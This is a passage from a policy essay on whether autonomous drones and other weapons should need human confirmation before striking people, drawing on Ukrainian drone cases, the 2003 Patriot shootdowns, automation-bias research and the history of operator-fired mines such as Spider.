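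Enemy infantry who leave their vehicles behind become safe from drones that have no link to an operator. That is a real military disadvantage on a front where small groups of soldiers advance on foot. But a force can still attack them with artillery, fibre-optic drones or any drone whose operator confirms them as targets before the link fails.

Drones without a link to an operator can still endanger civilians even if they are limited to attacking materiel. In May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. Western officials told the Financial Times that Russian electronic warfare might have caused the drones to select the wrong target, according to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*.

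### How often weapons strike people without confirmation

Reports of drones choosing their own targets in Ukraine go back to 2023. The early reports described Ukrainian drones attacking vehicles such as tanks, not infantry, and nobody confirmed any deaths at the time, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026). Ukraine's Saker Scout can use computer vision to recognise and attack preset classes of military target, in.gr reports, but this does not show how often it attacks without human approval. Russia's Lancet reportedly also has advanced autonomous targeting, but it is unclear how far a human takes part in the final decision.

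In March 2025 Bondar told Nover that "killer robots" had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine, according to *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Ukrainian military intelligence has since described a possible exception, the Russian V2U, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says has been in combat since February 2025. The agency says the V2U can select targets on board, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. This claim comes from Russia's enemy, and other observers were more cautious. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press in April 2026 that Russian operators still had to determine the target, which the drone could then pursue.

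The most direct claim about strikes on people comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He told New Scientist in June 2026 that a military unit had tested fully autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut two years earlier. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front and then searched for targets by themselves. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports ten drones and two dead soldiers.

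If his account is accurate, this was advance authorisation to strike anything in an area, which a confirmation rule would have forbidden. But the evidence is weak. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology and says he wasn't present. The quadcopters sent back no pictures, so the unit flew ordinary drones over the area afterwards, found the dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, and concluded that the quadcopters had hit them. The test took place near Bakhmut, so something else could have killed the soldiers. Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about the test, and Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated it. Defence industry sources told New Scientist that Ukraine currently forbids using AI for the final step of engaging a target.

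A Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is much better documented. A drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had picked its final target alone, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The Russian drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the half dozen in the group was transmitting. The onboard computers were not encrypted, so the investigators could read which kinds of objects the software had been trained to attack. The investigators were Ukrainian, but New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made those computers. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

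Yet this was probably not an anti-personnel strike. The operators sent the drone to the petrol station, and its software apparently chose the propane tanks there. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A rule requiring confirmation only for strikes on people would not have applied. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature would have ruled out the propane tanks, so the case supports that wider limit more than a confirmation rule alone.

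Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. No one has reported deaths from those attacks. Fedorov worries most that Russia will build drones with no communication links, and he wants Ukraine to build them first and leave regulation until later, as he explains in Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA*.

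The sources disagree about how much control humans still have over drones at the front. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cut off their operators. Two months later, Zhluktenko said that all the systems on the battlefield still had a human in the loop to a large extent. Both could be right if more drones can choose their own targets than do so. In April, a National Guard drone developer known as "Walrus" had told Euromaidan Press that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected its use to grow over the following 18 months.

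In late November 2026, activists still saw no widespread rollout of drones that strike independently, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Such weapons may have killed more people than the known cases suggest. A drone with no link to its operator sends nothing back, so even the unit that launched it may not know whom it hit.

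## Whether a human check makes strikes more accurate

A force that waits for an operator to confirm strikes loses some of them to delay, overload and jamming. But the operator may also stop a weapon from killing the force's own soldiers, wasting ammunition on a decoy, or killing civilians, which can turn an ally or a population against the campaign. An objection based only on lost strikes omits these benefits, which are military as well as moral.

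### One hundred proposed targets

Suppose software proposes strikes on 100 people, of whom 90 are valid targets and ten are mistakes. Without a check, the force strikes all 100. If an operator reviews the proposals and stops six of the ten mistakes, but also wrongly rejects 5% of the valid targets, or 4.5 on average, the force carries out 85.5 valid strikes and four wrong ones. The valid share rises from 90% to about 95.5%, but the force carries out 4.5 fewer valid strikes.

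If a wrong strike harms the force *R* times as much as a missed valid target, the check prevents harm equal to 6*R* missed targets and causes 4.5, so it is worthwhile whenever *R* is above 0.75. The table compares this operator with two others, one who is too cautious and one who approves almost everything.

| Operator | Valid strikes | Wrong strikes | Valid share | Check pays if *R* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
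| None | 90 | 10 | 90% | – |
| Stops 6 mistakes, rejects 4.5 valid targets | 85.5 | 4 | 95.5% | 0.75 |
| Stops 6 mistakes, rejects 9 valid targets | 81 | 4 | 95.3% | 1.5 |
| Stops 1 mistake, rejects 1 valid target | 89 | 9 | 90.8% | 1 |

These figures exclude the effect of delay. If 7.5% of the approved targets disappear during the check, as in the earlier ten-second example, *R* has to exceed about 1.7 for the first operator and 4.6 for the operator who approves almost everything but takes just as long.

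The value of *R* depends on the kind of mistake. If the software has picked out a dummy in uniform, the force wastes a drone, and whether that matters depends on whether drones or targets are scarce. With 100 drones and plenty of targets, the first operator's force gets 95.5 valid strikes instead of 90. If targets are scarce and drones are plentiful, it just loses 4.5 valid strikes. Most commanders would give up several chances to hit an enemy soldier to avoid killing one of their own. A civilian death is harder to put a number on, because the damage to the campaign may come months later.

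Better software makes the check less valuable. If 99 of the 100 proposals were valid, the same operator would stop 0.6 mistakes and reject almost five valid targets, so *R* would have to be above 8 for the check to be worthwhile. If only 60 were valid, he would stop 24 mistakes and reject three valid targets, and the check would be worthwhile if a wrong strike were more than an eighth as bad as missing a valid target. Critics who expect the software to become extremely accurate therefore have a reasonable argument, provided the software stays accurate where armies use it.

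### Patriot in Iraq

In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. A rule about strikes on people wouldn't cover Patriot, but the two cases are well documented and show how a human check can fail and what harm mistaken strikes can do.

The Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode that resembles confirmation, since it fires only after an operator authorises it. It also has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, much like a veto. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his more than 35 years of work with such systems as an Army psychologist. His early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. The Army came to rely on that mode anyway after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

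On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The plane's identification system had a fault, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed existing procedures.

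The crew had a minute to decide, six times as long as a ten-second check, but their decision did not prevent the mistake. They had little information with which to challenge the software and were not in the habit of challenging it.

Commanders then put launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for the crews to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing one person. The officer either didn't know or didn't remember what his order would set off.

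Hawley (2007) noted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US Patriot units fired at 11 targets in that campaign, two of which (18%) were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,500 friendly flights. A system can therefore handle more than 99.99% of friendly flights correctly and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of its engagements, because friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy targets.

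The same thing can happen with people. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents and 50 fighters, and the software finds every fighter but also flags 1% of the residents. Of the 150 strikes it proposes, 100 will be wrong. In a strip of land where nearly everyone is an enemy soldier, the same software would rarely propose a wrong strike. A human check therefore helps most in towns and least in the zone behind the enemy's front that is nearly empty of civilians, where jamming also means that a confirmation rule hinders strikes most.

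The Army also lost the use of the weapon because of the wrong strikes. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight and that the units launched nothing more in that phase of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. If it had, the two mistakes could have harmed the coalition far more than missing two targets would have.

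The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley is less hopeful because he thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and stepping in at the right moment. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". With a badly trained crew, Hawley writes, an automated weapon is in effect fully automated. His warning applies more directly to a veto, which requires this kind of monitoring, than to confirmation. But the Tornado case shows a crew can also approve a strike without really checking it.

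Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the causes of such accidents further back, in flaws in how militaries buy systems and develop their software. If that is right, a better operator is only part of the remedy. People can also make a correct machine worse. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew overrode it, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

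### What software can recognise

Telling a combatant from a civilian is harder than telling a missile from an aircraft, since two people may look and move alike. Ukrainian accounts of pilots spotting targets that software missed suggest that people still have an advantage. But failing to see a soldier is a different error from mistaking a farmer for one, and those accounts don't include a rate for either. A useful test would have to include medics, farmers with tools, and soldiers trying to surrender, because software that separates soldiers from empty fields 99% of the time could still do badly on these cases.

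Reliability was also at issue in 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, clashed with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Schneider that Anthropic's position was essentially that large language models are not right for this job, and he thought the company was probably correct. But he said the Pentagon was not using language models this way and had not been discussing it, which made the dispute needless.

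Even if Anthropic is right, its claim is weak evidence about a drone that recognises people with a much narrower image classifier. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticism of one type of military system often doesn't apply to another, and that debates should name the system they are about. Assessing a confirmation rule for strikes on people requires evidence about software that selects people.

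Horowitz also argued that commanders have strong reasons to insist on reliable weapons, because their own lives depend on them. That is true, but it did not prevent the Patriot shootdowns. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, and Hawley found that operators were not taught this in training. Hawley had written a paper on the dangers of automated air defence in 1992. After the shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

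### People and software together

Critics can also cite research from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, software alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall, 0.23 times the typical spread of individual results (Hedges' *g*), is usually considered small.

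The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the software, the two together did better than either alone, with an effect size of 0.46. When the software was better, adding a person made the result worse, with an effect size of 0.54. In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right about 55% of the time, the software about 73%, and the pair 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the software 73%, and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

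More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person, much as a confirmation rule does. The finding also seems to hold for newer software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and again found that human-AI pairs did better than people alone, by 0.53. The pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

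This research suggests that if software becomes better than operators at recognising combatants, adding an operator will, on average, reduce the number of correct decisions.

But a check can be useful even if it lowers overall accuracy, because a simple accuracy score gives a wrong strike and a missed target the same weight. In the table, the force makes 90 correct decisions out of 100 without the over-cautious operator and 87 with him (81 valid strikes and six correct refusals). An experiment that measured accuracy would count this as a loss, even though he reduces wrong strikes from ten to four. An army that cares twice as much about a wrong strike as about a missed target should still want him, unless the delay prevents too many other strikes.

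In the 2026 analysis, pairs also tended to do better when the person and the software handled different parts of the task. For a drone, the software might find and track people while the operator looks only for signs that a strike would be wrong, such as raised hands or a stretcher. This is a correlation, and nobody has shown that it holds for strikes. Still, dividing the work this way seems a better use of an operator than having him repeat what the software has just done.

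### Following bad advice

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In the worked example, reviewers with this bias approve the machine's mistakes. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice, which in the example means rejecting valid targets.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system and sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. People seem to become more willing to defer to AI when they know a little about it, and more wary when they know a lot. Those who knew least had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25%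 for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

Switching can be reasonable, however. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got only 2.65 out of five aircraft right on average, barely better than guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to advice, though a trained operator should have less.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The analysis covered the easier rounds in which AI advice contradicted a participant's first answer. The researchers estimated from their model that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the source was. But they rejected correct advice in 44.4% of all these disagreements,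 almost the same as the civilians' 45.1%.

This is encouraging about automation bias and suggests that training can help. The researchers can't show that training caused the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI, did much better in practice (77% correct against 52%), and were surveyed in 2025 rather than 2022, when the civilians were. The high rate of rejected good advice should worry an army more, because operators who behaved like this would refuse many valid targets.

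Neither result directly shows how often operators would approve strikes. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator confirming a strike usually sees the software's proposal first, which probably makes it easier to go along with. A force could copy the experiment by showing the operator the picture without a label and asking for a judgement before revealing the software's. This would take longer but make the check more independent.

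### Empty checks and hurried checks

An Israeli officer's statement that he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender seems to be the clearest wartime example of automation bias, but the account is disputed. Israel objects to it, and Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required. If so, commanders made the more important decision before any operator looked at a name. When commanders accept less certainty, operators receive more proposals, including more mistaken ones, and even a good operator will then let more wrong strikes through.

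If the officer's account is accurate, critics and defenders of confirmation can still draw opposite conclusions from it. A critic can say that people under pressure approve strikes without really checking them, so confirmation takes time and gets soldiers killed while stopping hardly any mistakes. It may even do harm, because commanders and the public believe that somebody has checked. On this view, an army that admitted this would drop the step and spend the money on better software.

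A defender can answer that a 20-second glance at a name was never a real check. Human Rights Watch's standard for ineffective supervision could apply to approvals too, and Gaza would then show what happens without a meaningful confirmation rule. A shortage of officers may not have caused the hurry either, since a handful could spend 20 minutes on each of 100 targets a day.

Anyone who defends confirmation should be able to say beforehand what an adequate check requires, including enough time, a usable picture of the situation and an operator who can refuse without punishment. Otherwise, they could dismiss any failure by saying that the check wasn't a real one. That answer can be fair, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and made a decision that their procedures allowed.

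An army could find out which side is right by planting known mistakes among the proposals that operators see in training. If operators stop 30 of 50 planted mistakes, they catch 60%, the rate in the worked example. The exercise would also show how many valid targets they reject. The army could then repeat it, giving operators 10 seconds, 20 seconds and a minute for each check. If they catch many more mistakes with more time, the shorter checks were too fast. If a minute and a better picture make no difference, the critics are right that those operators add little besides delay.

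## Anti-personnel mines with and without a human trigger

Armies argued about letting weapons attack people without a human decision long before drones could do it. A soldier decides where to bury an anti-personnel mine, but the person who steps on it sets it off, perhaps years later, without anyone looking at them first. When governments began to look for replacements in the 1990s, engineers added an operator who decided whether to detonate the weapon after its sensor detected someone. Officers then raised much the same objections that critics now raise to requiring human confirmation of drone strikes.

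In the terms used for drones, laying a mine is a very loose kind of advance authorisation. It fixes a place but often sets no time limit and no type of target beyond whoever steps there. The legal definition of a mine and the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons both contain the words "presence, proximity or contact".

Mines are an imperfect parallel for autonomous drones. A mine does not search, move or classify, so it can't follow a man into a trench or mistake a shovel for a rifle. Armies also use mines for a different purpose, to slow soldiers down and keep them off a piece of ground, often through fear alone. Much of the harm mines do to civilians comes after the war and can continue for 50 years, whereas a drone usually can't attack anyone once its battery is flat. Autonomous drones could therefore be useful even if mines were proven useless. But the history of mines does show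 what armies thought they would lose by putting a person back in charge of each explosion, and to some extent whether they were right.

### Twenty-six conflicts

The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996) examined whether these weapons had been worth having. Its main author was Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had been the United Nations' senior demining adviser. The military historian Geoffrey Best searched major military libraries for public documents, and the researchers consulted military officials from a dozen countries. The study covered 26 conflicts, from the North African campaign of 1942 to the border war between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. A group of officers met in Geneva in February 1996, added their own experience and unanimously agreed on the conclusions. By August 1997, 55 active and retired officers from 19 countries had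 endorsed them.

The study found no case in which anti-personnel mines played a major role in deciding a conflict. At best, they had marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines in Kuwait, including anti-vehicle mines. American planners expected one division to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but it took two hours. In Rhodesia, guerrillas with shovels crossed a 25-metre-wide border minefield in about two hours. The army widened the minefield to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, but guerrillas still crossed it.

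Rhodesian troops at first watched their minefield and covered it with guns, but they stopped after a few months because the border was too long. The officers in Geneva concluded that a border minefield needs continuous observation and direct fire to have any effect. This weakens the claim that weapons without operators save labour. Although mines go off without an operator, troops still have to guard the minefield to stop people from digging them up.

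Other officers disagreed. Military experts convened by the ICRC in January 1994 agreed unanimously that mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative, and blamed irregular forces for the humanitarian problem. A US Army briefing of August 1995 said that anti-personnel mines save American soldiers' lives, citing both world wars, Korea and the Gulf. According to the study, states rarely backed up such claims with evidence. Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, disputed a narrower point, writing that Australian troops in Vietnam had scrupulously fenced, marked and recorded their minefields and had cleared them before leaving.

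The study has weaknesses. The ICRC commissioned it after calling for a ban in 1994. Blagden and his colleagues also found that military historians had written little about the effects of anti-personnel mines, so part of their conclusion rests on missing evidence. Whether a weapon decided the war is also a hard test, and most rifles and mortars would fail it too. A platoon might care more about whether a mine gave it two extra minutes. According to the study, UN forces in Korea considered minefields a vital part of their defensive positions, even though the fields also injured their own men and Chinese infantry often walked through them.

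More recent wars offer evidence for both sides. The ICRC's *Measured in decades* (2026) notes that coalition forces breached extensive minefields around Baghdad within hours in 2003. But Russian minefields in southern Ukraine badly slowed the Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023. Those fields mixed anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, and Russian artillery, helicopters and drones covered them, so they had the observation and fire that the officers of 1996 thought essential. It is hard to say how much the anti-personnel mines added to the delay.

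### A soldier between the sensor and the charge

The 1996 study also describes something very close to a confirmation rule. Apartheid South Africa put sensors along a marked perimeter on one of its borders and mounted fragmentation charges on posts six metres high. When a sensor went off, a soldier in an armoured control post had to confirm before a charge could fire. He could also switch the system off to let farmers, cattle or patrols through. Vernon Joynt, of the South African mine-clearance and military firm Mechem, told the ICRC about the system. It reportedly caused no accidental killings or civilian casualties, though nobody seems to have checked this independently.

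He also estimated that a person who crosses a conventional minefield, with three mines per metre of front, has about a 10% chance of stepping on one. A continuous line of sensors would detect nearly everybody. The ICRC study therefore suggests that sensors and guns, with a human deciding whether to fire, could stop more infiltrators than mines do, with far fewer indiscriminate casualties.

As a rough calculation, suppose 100 soldiers take 100 seconds to cross mined ground, and the mines would hit about ten of them. An operator who needs ten seconds per person could also approve ten strikes, and two operators could approve 20. If 1,000 soldiers cross in the same 100 seconds, the mines might hit 100, as long as enough mines remain, but one operator could still approve only ten. The objection that operators can't keep up with the number of attackers is therefore weak for infiltrators and fairly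 strong for a human wave. The gap would be smaller if a single charge hit several people at once.

### The American search for alternatives

The United States did not sign the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. President Bill Clinton said it would sign if the Pentagon found alternatives by 2006, both for the mines used in Korea and for systems that mix anti-personnel with anti-tank mines. The Pentagon paid for an outside study, the National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001). Its committee scored 15 systems that might be ready in time, six against soldiers on foot and nine against vehicles. The committee admitted that its scoring was subjective, because it had no time for its own modelling or simulation.

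The most important candidate for use against people on foot was the forerunner of a weapon later called Spider. When an intruder set off a sensor, a signal went to the control panel of a soldier, who decided whether to fire a munition about as powerful as the old mines. The committee concluded that even with an operator always in control, the system would have "significant tactical advantages" over the existing M14 and M16 mines and would be less likely to kill friendly soldiers and civilians.

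The study committee expected no fully equivalent replacement by 2006 for systems that combine anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, but it thought an operator-controlled weapon could match or beat existing mines aimed only at people. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy covered the study under the headline *US Study Points to Need for Landmines Beyond 2006* (2001), which was fair for the combined systems but misleading about mines aimed only at people.

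The committee did not pretend that the operator came free. The National Research Council listed five weaknesses of human control.

1. If the operator is killed or disabled, the minefield stops working.
2. The enemy can cut the link between him and the munitions.
3. One person may struggle to process a lot of data under stress.
4. Bad weather and terrain can degrade some sensors, such as video.
5. An electromagnetic pulse could disable sensors and radios.

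It added that a weapon whose sensor is separate from its charge cannot, by definition, respond instantly. Nobody had measured how long the delay would be, and the committee recorded the operator's reaction time as unknown.

Its answer to the speed problem was to detect people earlier, using a field of sensors placed far enough forward that soldiers would have time to assess an intruder instead of reacting almost instantly. Soldiers defending a position can often gain time this way, but a drone arriving over a moving target can't. They can also protect the link more easily. A French system the committee assessed used a 150-metre cable to connect its firing panel to the launcher.

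### The battlefield override

The American commander in Korea asked for an option to take the soldier out of the loop in some situations, such as when he expected an attack by an overwhelming enemy force. A software change could provide this "battlefield override switch". With it on, each munition would go off when a victim triggered it, like any other mine, and would destroy itself after four hours.

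The National Research Council recorded three reasons for the switch. A very large attack might present more targets than the operator could handle. Troops who withdrew under fire could leave the munitions behind to delay the enemy, without leaving a soldier to operate them. And the munitions could protect anti-tank mines in thinly held sectors where nobody could watch the ground. The Council listed the operator's death as a weakness of human control rather than as a reason for the switch, though the switch would help there too if somebody had turned it on in time.

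The first reason is about too many targets, and the other two are about places where an army doesn't have, or doesn't want, a soldier. None is about a single target moving too fast for a human. Remote control can solve part of the problem of having no soldier there. The same study describes an anti-tank mine whose operator could sit three to five kilometres away, although the radio needed a clear line of sight. A retreating force could keep control from that distance for a while if it could see who was coming.

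The committee thought the choice was "really political", since engineers could build the weapon either way. It recommended writing both versions of the software and looking for an override that the treaty would allow.

Campaigners objected that the switch defeated the purpose of having a human trigger. Scott Stedjan of the United States Campaign to Ban Landmines called Spider "another conventional landmine with a switch" in The American Prospect's *Along Came Spider* (2006). The article also noted that an Army publication did not specify who would decide to use the override, or by what criteria. The emergency exception discussed earlier, for sentry guns at a trench about to be overrun, has the same problem unless the rule specifies both.

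At the end of 2005, Congress delayed the decision on producing Spider and told the Army to report first on the possible indiscriminate effects of new mine technologies. The override prompted this request, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Senators Move to Stop Landmine Production* (2006). Senators Patrick Leahy and Arlen Specter then proposed a ban on producing Spider with the override. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Tiptoeing around landmines* supported the weapon but agreed that the override made it equivalent to a banned mine. It urged the Bush administration to work with Congress so that the dispute would not end the whole programme.

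The Army gave up the override, and by early 2009 it was testing an operator-controlled version of Spider at Fort Bragg. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, later reported that the weapon "no longer has the capability to engage targets autonomously". It is unclear who made the decision. Lieutenant Colonel O'Neal Williams, an Army product manager, attributed the move away from victim-activated mines to national landmine policy. "A person in the loop has to actually press the button to detonate it," he said in Shephard Media's *US Army tests Spider 1A*. Congress was also pressing for the change.

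The US Army accepted a human trigger for each charge after one of its commanders had asked for a way to bypass it. But the Army could back up the weapon with artillery and aircraft, and its wars at the time were mostly against insurgents. It never faced a mass infantry attack in Korea that would have tested the decision.

### How Spider performed

A Spider field has up to 63 control units, each with up to six small grenade launchers, so a single control station may control 378 grenades. An operator who took ten seconds over each would need 63 minutes to fire them all. In practice he would fire only where somebody was crossing, and one grenade can hit several people. But a commander who expected a mass attack might still worry that the operator could not fire fast enough.

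Spider did badly in its early trials, for more ordinary reasons. DOT&E's *Spider XM7* reports that the Army postponed one trial from late 2008 to early 2009 because control units had failed in tests in August 2008. The Army nevertheless deployed 66 partial systems to meet an urgent request. DOT&E later judged that Spider had "demonstrated poor suitability" and was hard to sustain in an operational environment. The testers also found problems with complexity and training. In 2012 they reported that fixes had worked in contractor and government testing and were ready for a more realistic trial. DOT&E still warned about the number of batteries and the extra transport that units would need.

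Critics of confirmation could fairly object that human control adds expense and upkeep. A buried mine needs no radio, almost no training and no fresh batteries. The ICRC study put the price of a simple mine at about three dollars, while Congress budgeted more than $300 million for 907 Spider systems, or roughly $330,000 each. These are serious handicaps for an army that is poor or has a very long border to defend. They are much smaller for a force that has already bought drones with cameras and radios, because those drones carry most of the equipment an operator needs to confirm a strike.

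The Army kept Spider and improved it. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) describes a trial that lasted more than two weeks that October, and notes that Spider differs from a landmine only as long as a person stays in control and soldiers collect the munitions afterwards. A human trigger also doesn't guarantee that the operator checks the target carefully. When the Army planned to send Matrix, a related system, to Iraq in 2005, Human Rights Watch asked how a soldier could positively identify a target from a great distance.

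### The states that left the treaty

In 2025 the trend reversed in the countries next to Russia. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended on 18 March that their countries leave the Ottawa Convention, and Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave too. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the United Nations. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

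The four ministers said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the alliance's eastern flank. Russia has never joined the treaty and has used anti-personnel mines heavily in Ukraine. Finnish leaders also pointed to Russia's use of massed infantry there, the situation the American commander in Korea had in mind.

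Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty, so the Russian threat does not by itself explain why five other governments left. Those five also had different plans for the mines. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said in March 2025 that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use them. In December 2025, a Polish deputy defence minister said Poland intended to start making them again.

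Ukraine has the strongest claim to need every weapon it can get. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to leave the Mine Ban Treaty on 29 June 2025, arguing that Russia was using anti-personnel mines without restraint. But under the treaty, if a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war ends. Ukraine then told the United Nations that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

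American policy has changed with the president. George W. Bush's 2004 policy ended the use of mines that stay live indefinitely after 2010 but allowed those that destroy or deactivate themselves. Joe Biden limited anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2022, then in November 2024 approved sending Ukraine a type that can no longer detonate once its battery runs out. In December 2025 The Washington Post reported a memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's limits and ordered a new policy.

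Droege and Brehm (2025), two ICRC lawyers, see the challenges to the treaty as part of a wider threat to the protections of humanitarian law in *Anti-personnel mines*. In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, their colleagues Tollefsen and Evans argue on military grounds that new technology has made these mines much less relevant. That may well be true where drones watch the whole front, since a drone can find a soldier whom a mine would only have hit by chance. Their argument is less reassuring for a government that expects jamming, fog and more attackers than it has drone crews.

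The five states could have used weapons with a human trigger without leaving the treaty, which never banned charges that a soldier fires himself, such as the Claymore. Leaving gives a state the right to hold and use mines that their victims set off, so these governments evidently thought that operator-fired charges might not always be enough. But the reasons they gave were the threat, Russia's conduct and their own freedom of choice. They did not claim to have tried operator-fired charges and found the operators too slow.

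They therefore seem to have rejected the ban rather than human triggering. This only partly helps supporters of a confirmation rule, because a government that wants to keep its options open may refuse to sign one even if its own soldiers confirm nearly every strike.

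## Facing an adversary that has no confirmation rule

Critics can accept that delay, numbers and jamming each prevent only some of a force's strikes, and still object that a state can't safely give up those strikes when its adversary has no confirmation rule. Their argument has four steps.

1. Some adversaries will not confirm strikes on people.
2. An army that skips confirmation gains a real advantage.
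3. The advantage is large enough to matter.
4. So a state that keeps the rule fights at a disadvantage.

Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, said after a drone industry summit in Riga in May 2026 that "there must be a human in the loop", but that Britain must be able to remove the human when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He did not say when a commander might remove the human. The Financial Times reported his remarks in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. He also said that Britain had strict rules on autonomous weapons and would stick to them.

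Britain told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. But it defined these as weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. A minister could decide that in some contexts nobody needs to be involved at the moment of the strike, so Carns may be right that his view fits British policy. Britain has changed government since Carns spoke, but it is still investing heavily in autonomous systems. Its defence plan gives them more than $6.6 billion by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026).

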